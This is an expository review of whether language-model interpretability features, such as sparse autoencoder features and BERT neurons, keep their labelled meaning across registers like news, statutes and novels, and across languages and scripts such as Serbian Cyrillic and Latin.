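# Testing whether interpretability features hold across text registers and languages

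## Features, registers and what it means for a feature to generalise

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a language model stand for. At every layer, the model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers break these lists into smaller units called features and name each feature after the texts that activate it most. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) mention "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples in *Position*, a paper on what such features are good for. If a feature was named from web pages, its name doesn't show whether it will respond to the same thing in a court judgment, a novel or a page of Hindi. Researchers have tested this more often across languages than across registers, the varieties of language that go with situations such as legislating, reporting or telling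 a story.

### What a feature is and when it fires

The obvious unit to name would be the single neuron. But neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Most current work therefore uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. It takes an activation vector $x$ of $D$ numbers and encodes it as a vector $z$ of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is usually much larger than $D$:

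$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

It then rebuilds the original from $z$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ terms are learned weights, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry $z_i$ corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in the model's activation space. That direction is the feature, and $z_i$ measures how strongly it is present at this token. One SAE in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) has 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active on any one token.

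A feature fires at a token when its $z_i$ is above zero, and the condition for this depends on $\sigma$. Let $a_i$ be the encoder's value before $\sigma$ is applied. In the JumpReLU design, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), each feature has its own learned threshold $\tau_i$, and it keeps its value if $a_i$ exceeds $\tau_i$ and otherwise drops to zero. Instead of using thresholds, a top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and zeroes the rest, along with any that are negative. Whether a feature fires therefore also depends on the other features' values, so a feature with the same $a_i$ can fire in a plain sentence but not in one with a lot of other content. Batch top-k, a variant that Barez and colleagues describe, shares the budget across a whole batch of inputs during training and then switches to one fixed threshold for all features, so that when the SAE is used, firing no longer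 depends on other features' values.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE outputs a number for each feature but doesn't describe what the feature represents. To get descriptions, researchers run a body of text (a corpus) through the model, record where each feature fires, and give some of those passages to a second language model, which writes a short description, or label. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked, and asked what the passages had in common. A scoring model then received the label and a new mix of passages and had to pick out the ones on which the feature fires.

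A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest examples, they got concise labels that described those examples well but missed much of the feature's weaker activation. Sampling evenly across all strengths could produce labels too broad to mean anything. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches, using up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. It tests the label on separate articles that include passages where the feature is inactive.

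Better sampling does not change where the passages come from, though. The strongest examples are the strongest in the corpus that somebody searched, and if the corpus contains no statutes, no statute will be among them. Some features may not show up at all. In the RedPajama sample, 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature SAE never fired. In a version of the Pile, a varied collection that Paulo and colleagues consider closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% stayed silent. (Passage length mattered too: the 15% fell to 5% when they fed the model 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 256.)

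Label scores also change with the corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features on the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and computer code, and the features that ranked highest on one corpus were often not the highest on another. Some of this variation may come from features that are specific to one kind of text, but rankings also changed between similar corpora and between random samples of the same corpus. The Pile and C4 are both general web text, yet on one of the four scoring methods their ten highest-scoring features overlapped less than expected by chance. A label's lower score on legal text than on news is therefore weak evidence of a register effect until someone has measured how much the score varies between two samples of news. Neither this study nor that of Paulo and colleagues isolates register, because their corpora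 also differ in topic and sometimes language.

### Register, and what it is not

*Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in defining a register as a language variety "associated with a particular situation of use". The situation includes who is addressing whom, through what channel and for what purpose, and it affects the grammar. Storytelling uses past tenses and third-person pronouns, while academic prose favours abstract nouns and the passive voice, which take the agent out of the sentence. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) lists two other sources of variation alongside register: dialect, which depends on who is speaking or writing, and period, which depends on when.

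Here is roughly the same event, an eviction, in four registers:

- News: "A Leeds landlord evicted a family of four on Tuesday after they missed two months' rent."
- Statute: "Where rent remains unpaid for two months, the landlord may recover possession of the dwelling."
- Journal article: "Eviction followed two months of arrears, a shorter interval than earlier studies report."
- Novel: "They were two months behind, and on Tuesday the man came for the keys while the children were still at breakfast."

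The topic, language and script stay the same while the register changes, although the statute can give only the rule that covers the event, because statutes do not recount events. A sentence's language is the system it belongs to, such as English or Hindi, and its script is the set of characters used to write it. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so researchers have been able to change a sentence's script while keeping its words. Genre is harder to separate from register, and Argamon complains that computational work often uses "genre", "register" and "text type" interchangeably. Linguists who do separate them identify register by word choice and grammar, and genre by how the whole text is organised, such as the numbered sections of an act.

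Only two of the four sentences, those from the newspaper and the journal, contain any form of the word "evict". A feature tied to that word would activate on those two but not on the sentences from the statute and the novel, even though a reader recognises the concept in all four.

Linguists have found registers in every language they have examined closely, but those registers may not relate to one another in the same way everywhere. Li, Dunn and Nini (2022), in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, tested this with tweets and Wikipedia articles, comparing 10,000-word samples by how often common words or letter sequences occur in them. The two registers were clearly distinct in all 60 languages, and in most languages each was internally consistent to a similar degree. General web text was the most mixed of the three in all but two languages, and it was close to Wikipedia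 in Hindi, close to tweets in Amharic and in between in Tagalog. They conclude that register variation is universal, which is a broad claim to base on two written, online registers. The study has no separate legal, academic or literary corpora, and it measures texts, not models. It still supports treating register and language as separate factors that a test of features can vary one at a time. Its results also mean that web text in two languages may be two different mixtures of registers, so a feature that behaves differently on Hindi and Amharic web pages may be reacting to the language or to the mix of registers.

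### From a label to two predictions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify again across different instances or contexts. On that definition, anyone who calls something a feature for eviction is making a claim about both statutes and novels, whatever corpus the label came from. They are predicting that, in every kind of text, the feature fires where eviction is present and does not fire where it is absent.

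In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, activate on all and only the strings described by their GPT-4-generated labels. They sampled 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 on the usual test, in which GPT-4 predicts a neuron's activations from its label. Even so, the neurons activated on only 64% of the strings that fit their labels, and only half of the strings that activated a neuron fit its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on Wednesday but not Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

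A label can score well and still fit a neuron badly because the usual score rested on only ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The score would reveal this error only if "2001" appeared in the random passages, which it almost never would. A register that is rare in the corpus, or missing from it, goes unchecked for the same reason.

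Two rates capture the predictions, and each needs calculating separately for every register and language $r$:

$$H_r = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept present},\, r)$$

$$F_r = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept absent},\, r)$$

The hit rate, $H_r$, is, of the texts that contain the concept, the share on which the feature fires. The false-alarm rate, $F_r$, is the same share for texts that don't contain the concept. The 64% above is a hit rate, although Huang and colleagues call it precision because they treat the label as the predictor. Unlike $F_r$, their other figure, the half, depends on how common the concept is in the texts, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

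Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate is enough alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of pets, all of them dogs or cats. If the neuron is labelled "dog", its hit rate is perfect because it activates on every dog, and only the false alarms on cats show that the label is too narrow. If it is labelled "animal", there are no false alarms, and only the misses on wild animals show that the label is too broad. Both kinds of mistake can occur within a single register.

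The texts without the concept have to come from the same register and language as the texts with it. If the eviction texts are all statutes and the comparison texts are all news, a feature that fires on any legal prose will look like a perfect eviction feature. The texts also need to be similar in length if the feature counts as firing on a text whenever it fires on at least one token, because a long statute gives it more chances to fire than a short news item.

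Published examples of features rarely come with both a miss rate and a false-positive rate. Peng and colleagues reproduce a set of texts that activate a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire", including English texts, a French phrase about the "empire d'Orient" and a Spanish one about the eastern Roman emperor. These are evidence that the feature fires on the concept in more than one language. But the texts were chosen because the feature fired on them, so they cannot show how often it misses the empire in French, or how often it fires on French texts about something else.

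### Three possible results

Suppose a feature is labelled "eviction", and someone measures both rates in news and in statutes. The figures here are invented to show the patterns to look for.

| Result | News: hits / false alarms | Statutes: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Concept feature | 90% / 2% | 85% / 3% |
| Context detector | 3% / 3% | 95% / 95% |
| Context-bound feature | 90% / 2% | 10% / 2% |

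A concept feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it in every register and language tested, though a third register could still break the pattern. A context detector fires on a register, language or script regardless of what the text is about. The one in the table fires on statutes, and its hit rate there is higher than the concept feature's, so a hit rate from one register can be very misleading. A context-bound feature tracks the concept only in some registers or languages. The one in the table fires on evictions in newspapers but misses most of them in legislation.

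"Arabic text" is an accurate label for a context detector that fires on Arabic text, and the model may well use that information. The artefact arises when someone misinterprets what a context detector responds to. If they search only a corpus of housing law, the strongest examples of a statute detector will all concern landlords and tenants. "Eviction" will then look like a sensible label, and no further passage from that corpus will contradict it. Something similar happened with neuron 221 of the language model BERT, whose strongest examples suggested different concepts in different corpora. A context-bound feature can lead to a milder version of the same mistake, in which the label is right for the texts examined but is wrongly assumed to hold for others.

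These mistakes matter most when somebody acts on the label. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs to auditors for discovering concepts that bias a model's output. An auditor who mistakes a statute detector for an eviction feature could report that a model treats evicted tenants differently when the model is actually responding to legal language. For someone who monitors a model in use, the context-bound feature is the bigger danger. A monitor built and checked on English web text may fail to fire on contracts or on Hindi, and its operator can't tell whether it missed what it was supposed to catch or there was nothing to catch.

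## What the same unit responds to in different corpora

The best-known context artefact in a language model comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked whether single neurons in BERT, a model Google released in 2018, have meanings that a person can name. They studied neurons because researchers had not yet begun using SAEs on language models. Their texts were in English, so the study gives no evidence about languages. It gives some evidence about registers, but the corpora also differed in topic, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

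### Three readings of one neuron

BERT puts a marker token at the start of every input, and its final layer turns that token into a list of 768 numbers that can represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected these lists for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The study calls each of the 768 positions a neuron. A neuron has no firing threshold, so the researchers ranked the sentences by their value at that position and read the top ones.

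For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked what a song meant. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In each of the three top sentences the paper prints from the novels, someone takes an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To find out how common such patterns were, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three sentences in a set shared. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction $v$, or random sentences. To find the top sentences for a direction, the researchers ranked sentences by the dot product $\langle x, v\rangle$, where $x$ is a sentence's list, instead of by the value at one position in $x$. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences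 were top-ranked or random.

| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the corpora, but that average may rest on only a few neurons. The paper describes 25 neurons, yet its counts for the four corpora add up to 25, so it appears to count a neuron again for each corpus it was examined in. A more damaging result is that random directions looked meaningful about as often as neurons did. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a better unit of meaning than a random direction.

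### Why the readings change

This is partly because each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A simple linear classifier could distinguish the four corpora with high accuracy. Searching along one direction therefore leads to different kinds of sentences in the novels than on Quora.

This explains why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point to local clustering. BERT places similar sentences close together, so when a sentence ranks highly on some direction, its neighbours tend to as well, and the top ten can share a subject that the direction doesn't encode. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among the top sentences with those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the corpus. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), averaged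 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. These results are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the patterns come mainly from clustering, because both values are close to zero and the difference was not statistically significant within either Wikipedia set alone.

Outlying sentences matter too. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the farthest 1%, or even 10%.

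The last cause is the annotators. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, so some of the patterns were probably imagined.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which a model could hold a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only inside the region that one corpus fills.
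- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics, for example, may form a cluster even though there is no line along which mathematics steadily increases.

A feature is a concept feature only if it tracks a global concept. One that tracks a dataset-level concept would be a context-bound feature. A label based on a local concept is a context artefact, because no direction tracks that concept.

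### How much carries over between corpora

A neuron's top sentences can't show which of these it has, so the researchers also tested each neuron across its whole range of values. They took the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences into five equal groups, from the neuron's lowest values to its highest, and counted how often each token appeared in each group. A neuron-token pair is monotonic if the count rises at every step or falls at every step.

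Five different counts can be ordered in $5! = 120$ ways, two of which are monotonic, so the chance level for one corpus is $2/120$, or 1.7%. The measured rates were far higher, from 22.7% in the question-answering passages to 29.6% in the random Wikipedia sample. Only 1.9% of pairs were monotonic in all four corpora.

That 1.9% looks like chance, but the paper's 1.7% applies to a single corpus. For four corpora the chance level is

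$$\left(\tfrac{1}{60}\right)^4 \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000{,}000}$$

The 768 neurons and 915 tokens form about 703,000 pairs. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce even one match among them, but the measured 1.9% is about 13,000 pairs. If we instead take the high single-corpus rates as given and assume only that the corpora are unrelated, multiplying the four rates gives a stricter baseline of 0.5%, still well below 1.9%. BERT therefore does seem to have some global directions.

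The same arithmetic applies to each pair of corpora. The third column below is the product of the two single-corpus rates, and the fourth counts only the cases that rise in every corpus or fall in every corpus.

| Corpora | Monotonic in each | Expected if unrelated | Same direction in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering passages and random Wikipedia | 10.9% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Novels and random Wikipedia | 9.9% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
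| Novels and question-answering passages | 7.4% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Novels and Quora | 9.2% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Quora and random Wikipedia | 9.8% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Quora and question-answering passages | 7.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The two Wikipedia sets, which share a register, agree much more than any other two corpora. Their rate of agreement is about 60% above what unrelated corpora would give, compared with roughly 20% for other pairings. Almost none of their monotonic pairs reverse direction, while between an eighth and a fifth do in the other comparisons. For example, a word can become more common as a neuron's value rises in novels but rarer as the value rises in Wikipedia.

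Only 6 to 8% of the pairs that are monotonic in any one corpus are monotonic in all four. Noise exaggerates this loss, because a token with 100 occurrences has only about 20 in each group, so a small fluctuation can break the order. The tokens that most often stay monotonic across corpora are also of little use for studying concepts like eviction. The quotation mark comes first, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was", and the only noun in the top twenty is "god". Such words vary in frequency between registers, so some of BERT's global directions may follow style more than subject.

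### Do better methods or better units escape the problem?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting readings to polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. On this view, the three labels for neuron 221 are incomplete rather than false, because each corpus shows a different part of what the neuron does. SAEs should then help, because they are designed to separate such mixtures. They will help less if the conflict comes from narrow corpora and clustering. The random directions don't show which explanation is right, because a random direction overlaps slightly with many features and could also respond to several of them.

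Another possible cause is the reliance on top examples. Someone who reads only these won't notice when a label is too broad, such as "animal" for the pet neuron in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. The paper tested 18 ways of scoring labels. For each one, it made the correct label too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell. Scoring on top examples alone failed this test, and so did scoring on top examples mixed with a few random ones. Only five measures passed, including the correlation between the label and the neuron's activations.

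A better score, one that also counted song questions with low values and other questions with high values, would probably have weakened the case for neuron 221's song label. But a label that passes every such test on Quora questions can still fail on Wikipedia text. The paper advises testing a label on data not used to write it, but a new batch of Quora questions would meet that requirement and could still miss the failure on Wikipedia.

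Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that some neurons may avoid the illusion. They study two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and focus on neurons whose output weights closely match one token. When such a neuron is strongly active, it pushes the model to predict that token next, so they argue that it is likely to have the same function in any context. They also cite the variety of the Pile, the dataset from which they drew their prompts. In each of the 50 cases they tabulate, the top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, and usually from four or more.

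The first reason is stronger because it identifies the neuron's token from the model's weights, which doesn't depend on a corpus. But it concerns the neuron's effect on the output, and Neo and colleagues found that what activates a neuron can vary. For example, different parts of the model activate the neuron for "number" in "number one" and in "passport number". They didn't compare a neuron's behaviour across parts of the Pile, and they concede that the illusion could return if the neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The argument also covers only neurons tied to a single word, and a concept like eviction may not have one.

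Nobody appears to have repeated the BERT study on SAE features. The closest work is by Paulo and colleagues, who scored features of Gemma 2 9B on RedPajama-v2 and the Pile. The active features were about equally interpretable on both. This is reassuring about the features' quality but doesn't test for the illusion, because neuron 221 was also easy to interpret in every corpus. Repeating the study would require writing a label from each corpus separately and testing it on the others.

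The result for random directions may have a counterpart in SAEs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. A good interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own concepts, let alone concepts that hold across registers.

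### Units that mark a kind of text

Some units respond to the kind of text itself. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such units in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognise a property of a text from one or a few neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and used the averages to try to predict the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code files, and which part of the Pile a document came from.

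Researchers found neurons that were active almost only in French, in code written in the language Go, or in US patent documents. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use it. When the researchers set such a neuron to zero, the model became worse at predicting that kind of text, but its predictions on other text hardly changed. Removing one neuron raised the error on French passages by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

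These neurons are approximate context detectors. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments, and the French neuron also responds to French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a random sample would probably miss rare inputs that a neuron responds to, and recommend reading the neuron's top examples in collections where the expected language or topic hardly occurs.

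The evidence is better for language than for register. The parliamentary proceedings are translations of the same debates, so a neuron that separates French from German there is unlikely to be responding to topic or register. Patents differ from the rest of the Pile in topic, register and layout, so the patent neuron might be responding to legal phrasing, engineering vocabulary or standard headings.

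Other neurons in the study show how the choice of texts can mislead. The researchers found one neuron using the names of hockey players, but it turned out to respond to Canada. Another scored almost perfectly on the usual measure for detecting the titles of academic papers, yet titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. It activated on only a small fraction of the text outside titles, but there was so much of that text that these activations outnumbered the ones on titles. The strongest examples can also change with how much of a single corpus is searched. When the researchers searched 300 million tokens of the Pile, one neuron seemed to respond to many unrelated phrases. When they searched 10 billion, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

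A small series of 2026 posts on the forum LessWrong looks for similar units among SAE features. *A black box made less opaque part 1* ran short texts in seven categories, including Python code, non-English text and formal English, through GPT-2 Small. It gives each feature a "specialist score", which is the number of texts inside a category on which the feature's activation reaches 5, minus the number outside the category. An earlier draft, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, reports that with ten texts per category, the best features scored 5 to 10 for Python, mathematics and social-media posts but only 1 or 2 for formal and non-English text. LessWrong automatically rejected that draft under its rule against text written with heavy help from language models.

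Those low scores are hard to interpret because the formula subtracts counts, not rates. A feature that reaches the threshold on all ten formal texts and eight of the sixty others (a 100% hit rate and a 13% false-alarm rate) scores 2, the same as a feature that reaches it on two formal texts and no others (20% and 0%). The non-English category also mixed Chinese, Arabic and French, so a feature for just one of these languages could not score highly.

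*A black box made less opaque part 2* tested the features from the first part on new texts in the same categories, and most of the features responded weakly. According to the post, the exact wording of the original texts had determined which features ranked highest. The post then compared 241 sets of texts, each expressing one idea in different forms, such as a reference to an article of a statute and the plainer "Based on what the law says". Two forms of the same material typically shared about one of their top five specialist features. In *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third part, the overlap was only slightly higher for Gemma 2 9B.

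The author concludes that specialist features detect the form of a text, not its meaning. This may be true of the features in those short lists, but a feature that ranks fifth for one form and sixth for another counts as not shared. Among the twenty most active features of any kind, Gemma's overlap was 60%. In the third part, the author also removed specialist features to see whether the model's answers changed. Removing the Spanish one changed about 91% of answers at one layer, while removing those for formal English changed almost none at any layer. But the correct answers to the formal prompts were facts that are the same in any register, such as the year of George Washington's birth, so the test was unlikely to show an effect.

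One author produced the series and had a language model write the texts, many of which are only a few words long. The author has low confidence that the findings of the first two parts apply to newer models, and moderate confidence that those of the third do.

### Topic and register change together

Comparing ordinary corpora cannot separate register from topic, because writers don't choose the two independently. For example, people ask about songs on Quora and describe battles on Wikipedia. If a feature fires more on housing law than on novels, it could be responding to evictions or to the language of statutes, and adding more text to both corpora would only make the estimates of the two firing rates more precise.

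To tell whether a feature responds to topic or register, researchers need the texts that both corpora lack, such as a statute about fishing quotas and a novel in which a family loses its home. With all four combinations of topic and register, they can calculate how much of the feature's behaviour each accounts for. A very large collection will contain some of the rare combinations, but these tend to be unusual in other ways. For example, an eviction in a novel may take place in 1840 or come up only in dialogue. Translators have already produced many of the texts needed to compare languages, such as those for the European Parliament. Few people rewrite statutes as fiction, so researchers usually have to make the texts for comparing registers themselves.

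## The same sentence in other languages, scripts and wordings

Keeping a text's meaning fixed while changing one other thing at a time can separate what the text is about from how it is written. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) does this for language, script and wording, but not for register. The study uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a public collection of English sentences with professional translations into about 200 languages. The 300 sentences come in roughly equal numbers from Wikinews, Wikibooks and the travel guide Wikivoyage.

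Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic script and Serbian in Latin script. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Two native speakers per language checked the results and corrected 4% of the paraphrases in English, 9% in Russian and 29% in Serbian.

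The study includes Serbian because it is written in two alphabets, so the script can be changed without changing the language. A fixed rule converts Cyrillic text to Latin without losing information, so both versions have the same words in the same order. Translating from English to Russian changes the vocabulary and grammar as well as the script.

Gemma-3-27B, the model Karne studied, splits the average sentence into 45 tokens in Serbian Cyrillic and 39.5 in Serbian Latin. It was probably also trained on less Cyrillic text, since Karne cites a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The two versions of a sentence have the same meaning, so a difference between them can't come from meaning, but it could come from the letters, the way the model splits them or the amount of training text in each script.

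### How many features stay active

Karne first compared whole sets of features. For each text, the study records which SAE features fire at the last token. The overlap between two such sets $A$ and $B$ is their Jaccard index, the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an English sentence activates features 1 to 6 and its Russian translation activates features 4 to 9. They share three of the nine features, so $J$ is 0.33, even though half of each sentence's features also fire on the other. When two sets are the same size, the fraction of each set that also appears in the other is $2J/(1+J)$. The last column below applies this formula to the averages to make them easier to interpret.

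| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard | Approximate share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.66 | 80% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

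The last two rows matter most. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase have almost nothing in common except their meaning, yet they share far more features than two unrelated sentences. Some features must therefore respond to something close to meaning. The 0.13 for unrelated sentences is still well above chance, so some features must fire on a wide range of sentences. At layer 31, for example, a text activates about 22 of the SAE's 16,384 features, and two random sets of that size would almost never overlap.

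The overlap between English and Russian peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then falls towards the output. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) similarly found that bilingual features were most prominent in the middle layers of models trained mainly on English and Japanese. Early in training, the features they examined fired on unrelated words in both languages. Later, most features specialised in one language, and later still, many fired on words with the same meaning in both, such as "ritual" and its Japanese equivalent. They counted only activations above 70% of a feature's maximum, so a feature they classed as English may also fire weakly on Japanese.

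Jaccard values depend heavily on the model and the SAE. When Karne repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with a different kind of SAE, the average for script was 0.48 instead of 0.73, although script still had the highest overlap. A value of 0.5 in one study and 0.3 in another is therefore not evidence that the first model shares more features between languages.

### Do individual features carry over?

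Even a high overlap between two versions doesn't show whether they share a particular feature, such as the one labelled "airport". To test individual features, Karne took labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, for the four layers of Gemma-3-27B that had them. For each sentence, Karne selected the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, then used a language model to discard the third of the labels that described spelling, formatting or a particular language instead of content.

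This leaves a pool $P$ of pairs, each made up of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$. The miss rate for a version $v$, such as Serbian Latin, is the share of pairs in which the feature stays silent on that version:

$$\text{miss}_v = \frac{\#\{(i,s) \in P : i \text{ does not fire on version } v \text{ of } s\}}{\#P}$$

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
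|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features miss 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian sentences, averaged over the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. One of these features, labelled "Muslim", fires on a sentence about Muhammad in English, Russian and Serbian Latin but not in Serbian Cyrillic. By contrast, a layer-16 feature for banks fires on a sentence about the only bank in the Falkland Islands' capital in every version except Serbian Latin.

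The ratio of the two scripts' miss rates is indistinguishable from 1 at layer 16, but at layer 53 its 95% interval runs from 1.23 to 1.48. With the four layers pooled, Cyrillic has the higher miss rate in every topic group, including science and travel. The gap also grows with depth in the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of the model. Labels by a second language model and the pool before Karne removed any labels both gave nearly the same ratios. This suggests that the gap comes from the features themselves rather than their labels.

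Features that fire on everything would also have a low miss rate, so an appendix to the study gives miss rates on the unrelated sentences too. Subtracting each miss rate from 100% gives an approximate hit rate or, for the unrelated sentences, an approximate false-alarm rate.

| Version | Layer 16: same meaning / unrelated | Layer 53: same meaning / unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% / 21.7% | 92.7% / 5.5% |
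| Russian | 83.4% / 23.2% | 84.6% / 4.9% |
| Serbian Latin | 79.2% / 22.6% | 74.4% / 4.7% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 78.7% / 22.4% | 65.4% / 3.7% |

At layer 53, the features distinguish a sentence's meaning from unrelated text in all four versions, including the one with the most misses. These results are averages, so some individual features could still fail completely in Serbian, but most of the pool carries over.

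The controls also change the apparent trend with depth. Karne concludes that reliability across languages gets worse in deeper layers, and the Serbian miss rate does rise. But the features in early layers fire on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so some of their apparent hits come from firing often. Subtracting the rate of firing on unrelated sentences from the hit rate leaves 56 points for Serbian Cyrillic at layer 16 and 62 at layer 53, compared with 64 and 87 for English. On this measure, the features get no worse at Serbian with depth, but they improve much more in English.

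However, the layer-16 controls are imprecise. The 95% interval for how often the features fire on unrelated English runs from about 8% to 32%. This is probably because a few features that fire on most sentences make up a large share of the 1,072 pairs. One such feature could account for up to 300 of them.

### How the selection favours English and Russian

Karne calls the selection strict because every feature in the test had already responded to the same meaning in English and Russian. If even these features fail to respond in Serbian, features not selected this way will probably fail more often. This is a fair argument about how far labels can be trusted in Serbian, but choosing features that already work in English and Russian makes the comparison between languages unfair.

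Suppose a model has 300 features and treats English and Serbian identically. A hundred features work in English, Serbian and Russian, a hundred work only in English and Russian, and a hundred work only in Serbian and Russian. A researcher who keeps only the features that fire in English and Russian will discard the last group. The remaining 200 all work in English, but only half work in Serbian. Selecting on Serbian and Russian would reverse the result.

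Some or all of the fourfold gap between English and Serbian at layer 53 is therefore an effect of the selection. Karne suggests that features fail more often on forms of text that are rarer in training data, and the order of the miss rates fits that. English accounts for 40 to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. But the selection would also give Serbian the highest miss rate. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with Serbian among the languages used for selection and English left out.

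The ratio between the scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. The selection used one text in Latin letters and one in Cyrillic. If either Serbian version had an advantage, it should have been the Cyrillic one, which shares its script with Russian, a closely related language, but the Cyrillic version had the higher miss rate.

### What a miss means

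The study checks only the last token of each sentence, which in the published examples is nearly always a full stop or a quotation mark. A feature for airports could fire on the word "airport" in the middle of a Serbian sentence, be inactive by the last token and still count as a miss. Languages also order their words differently, so the last token follows different words in each translation. This can't explain the script gap, since the two Serbian versions have the same word order. Karne tried averaging over all the tokens or taking their maximum, but only when comparing whole sets. Averages varied erratically between layers, and with the maximum nearly every pair of texts looked alike.

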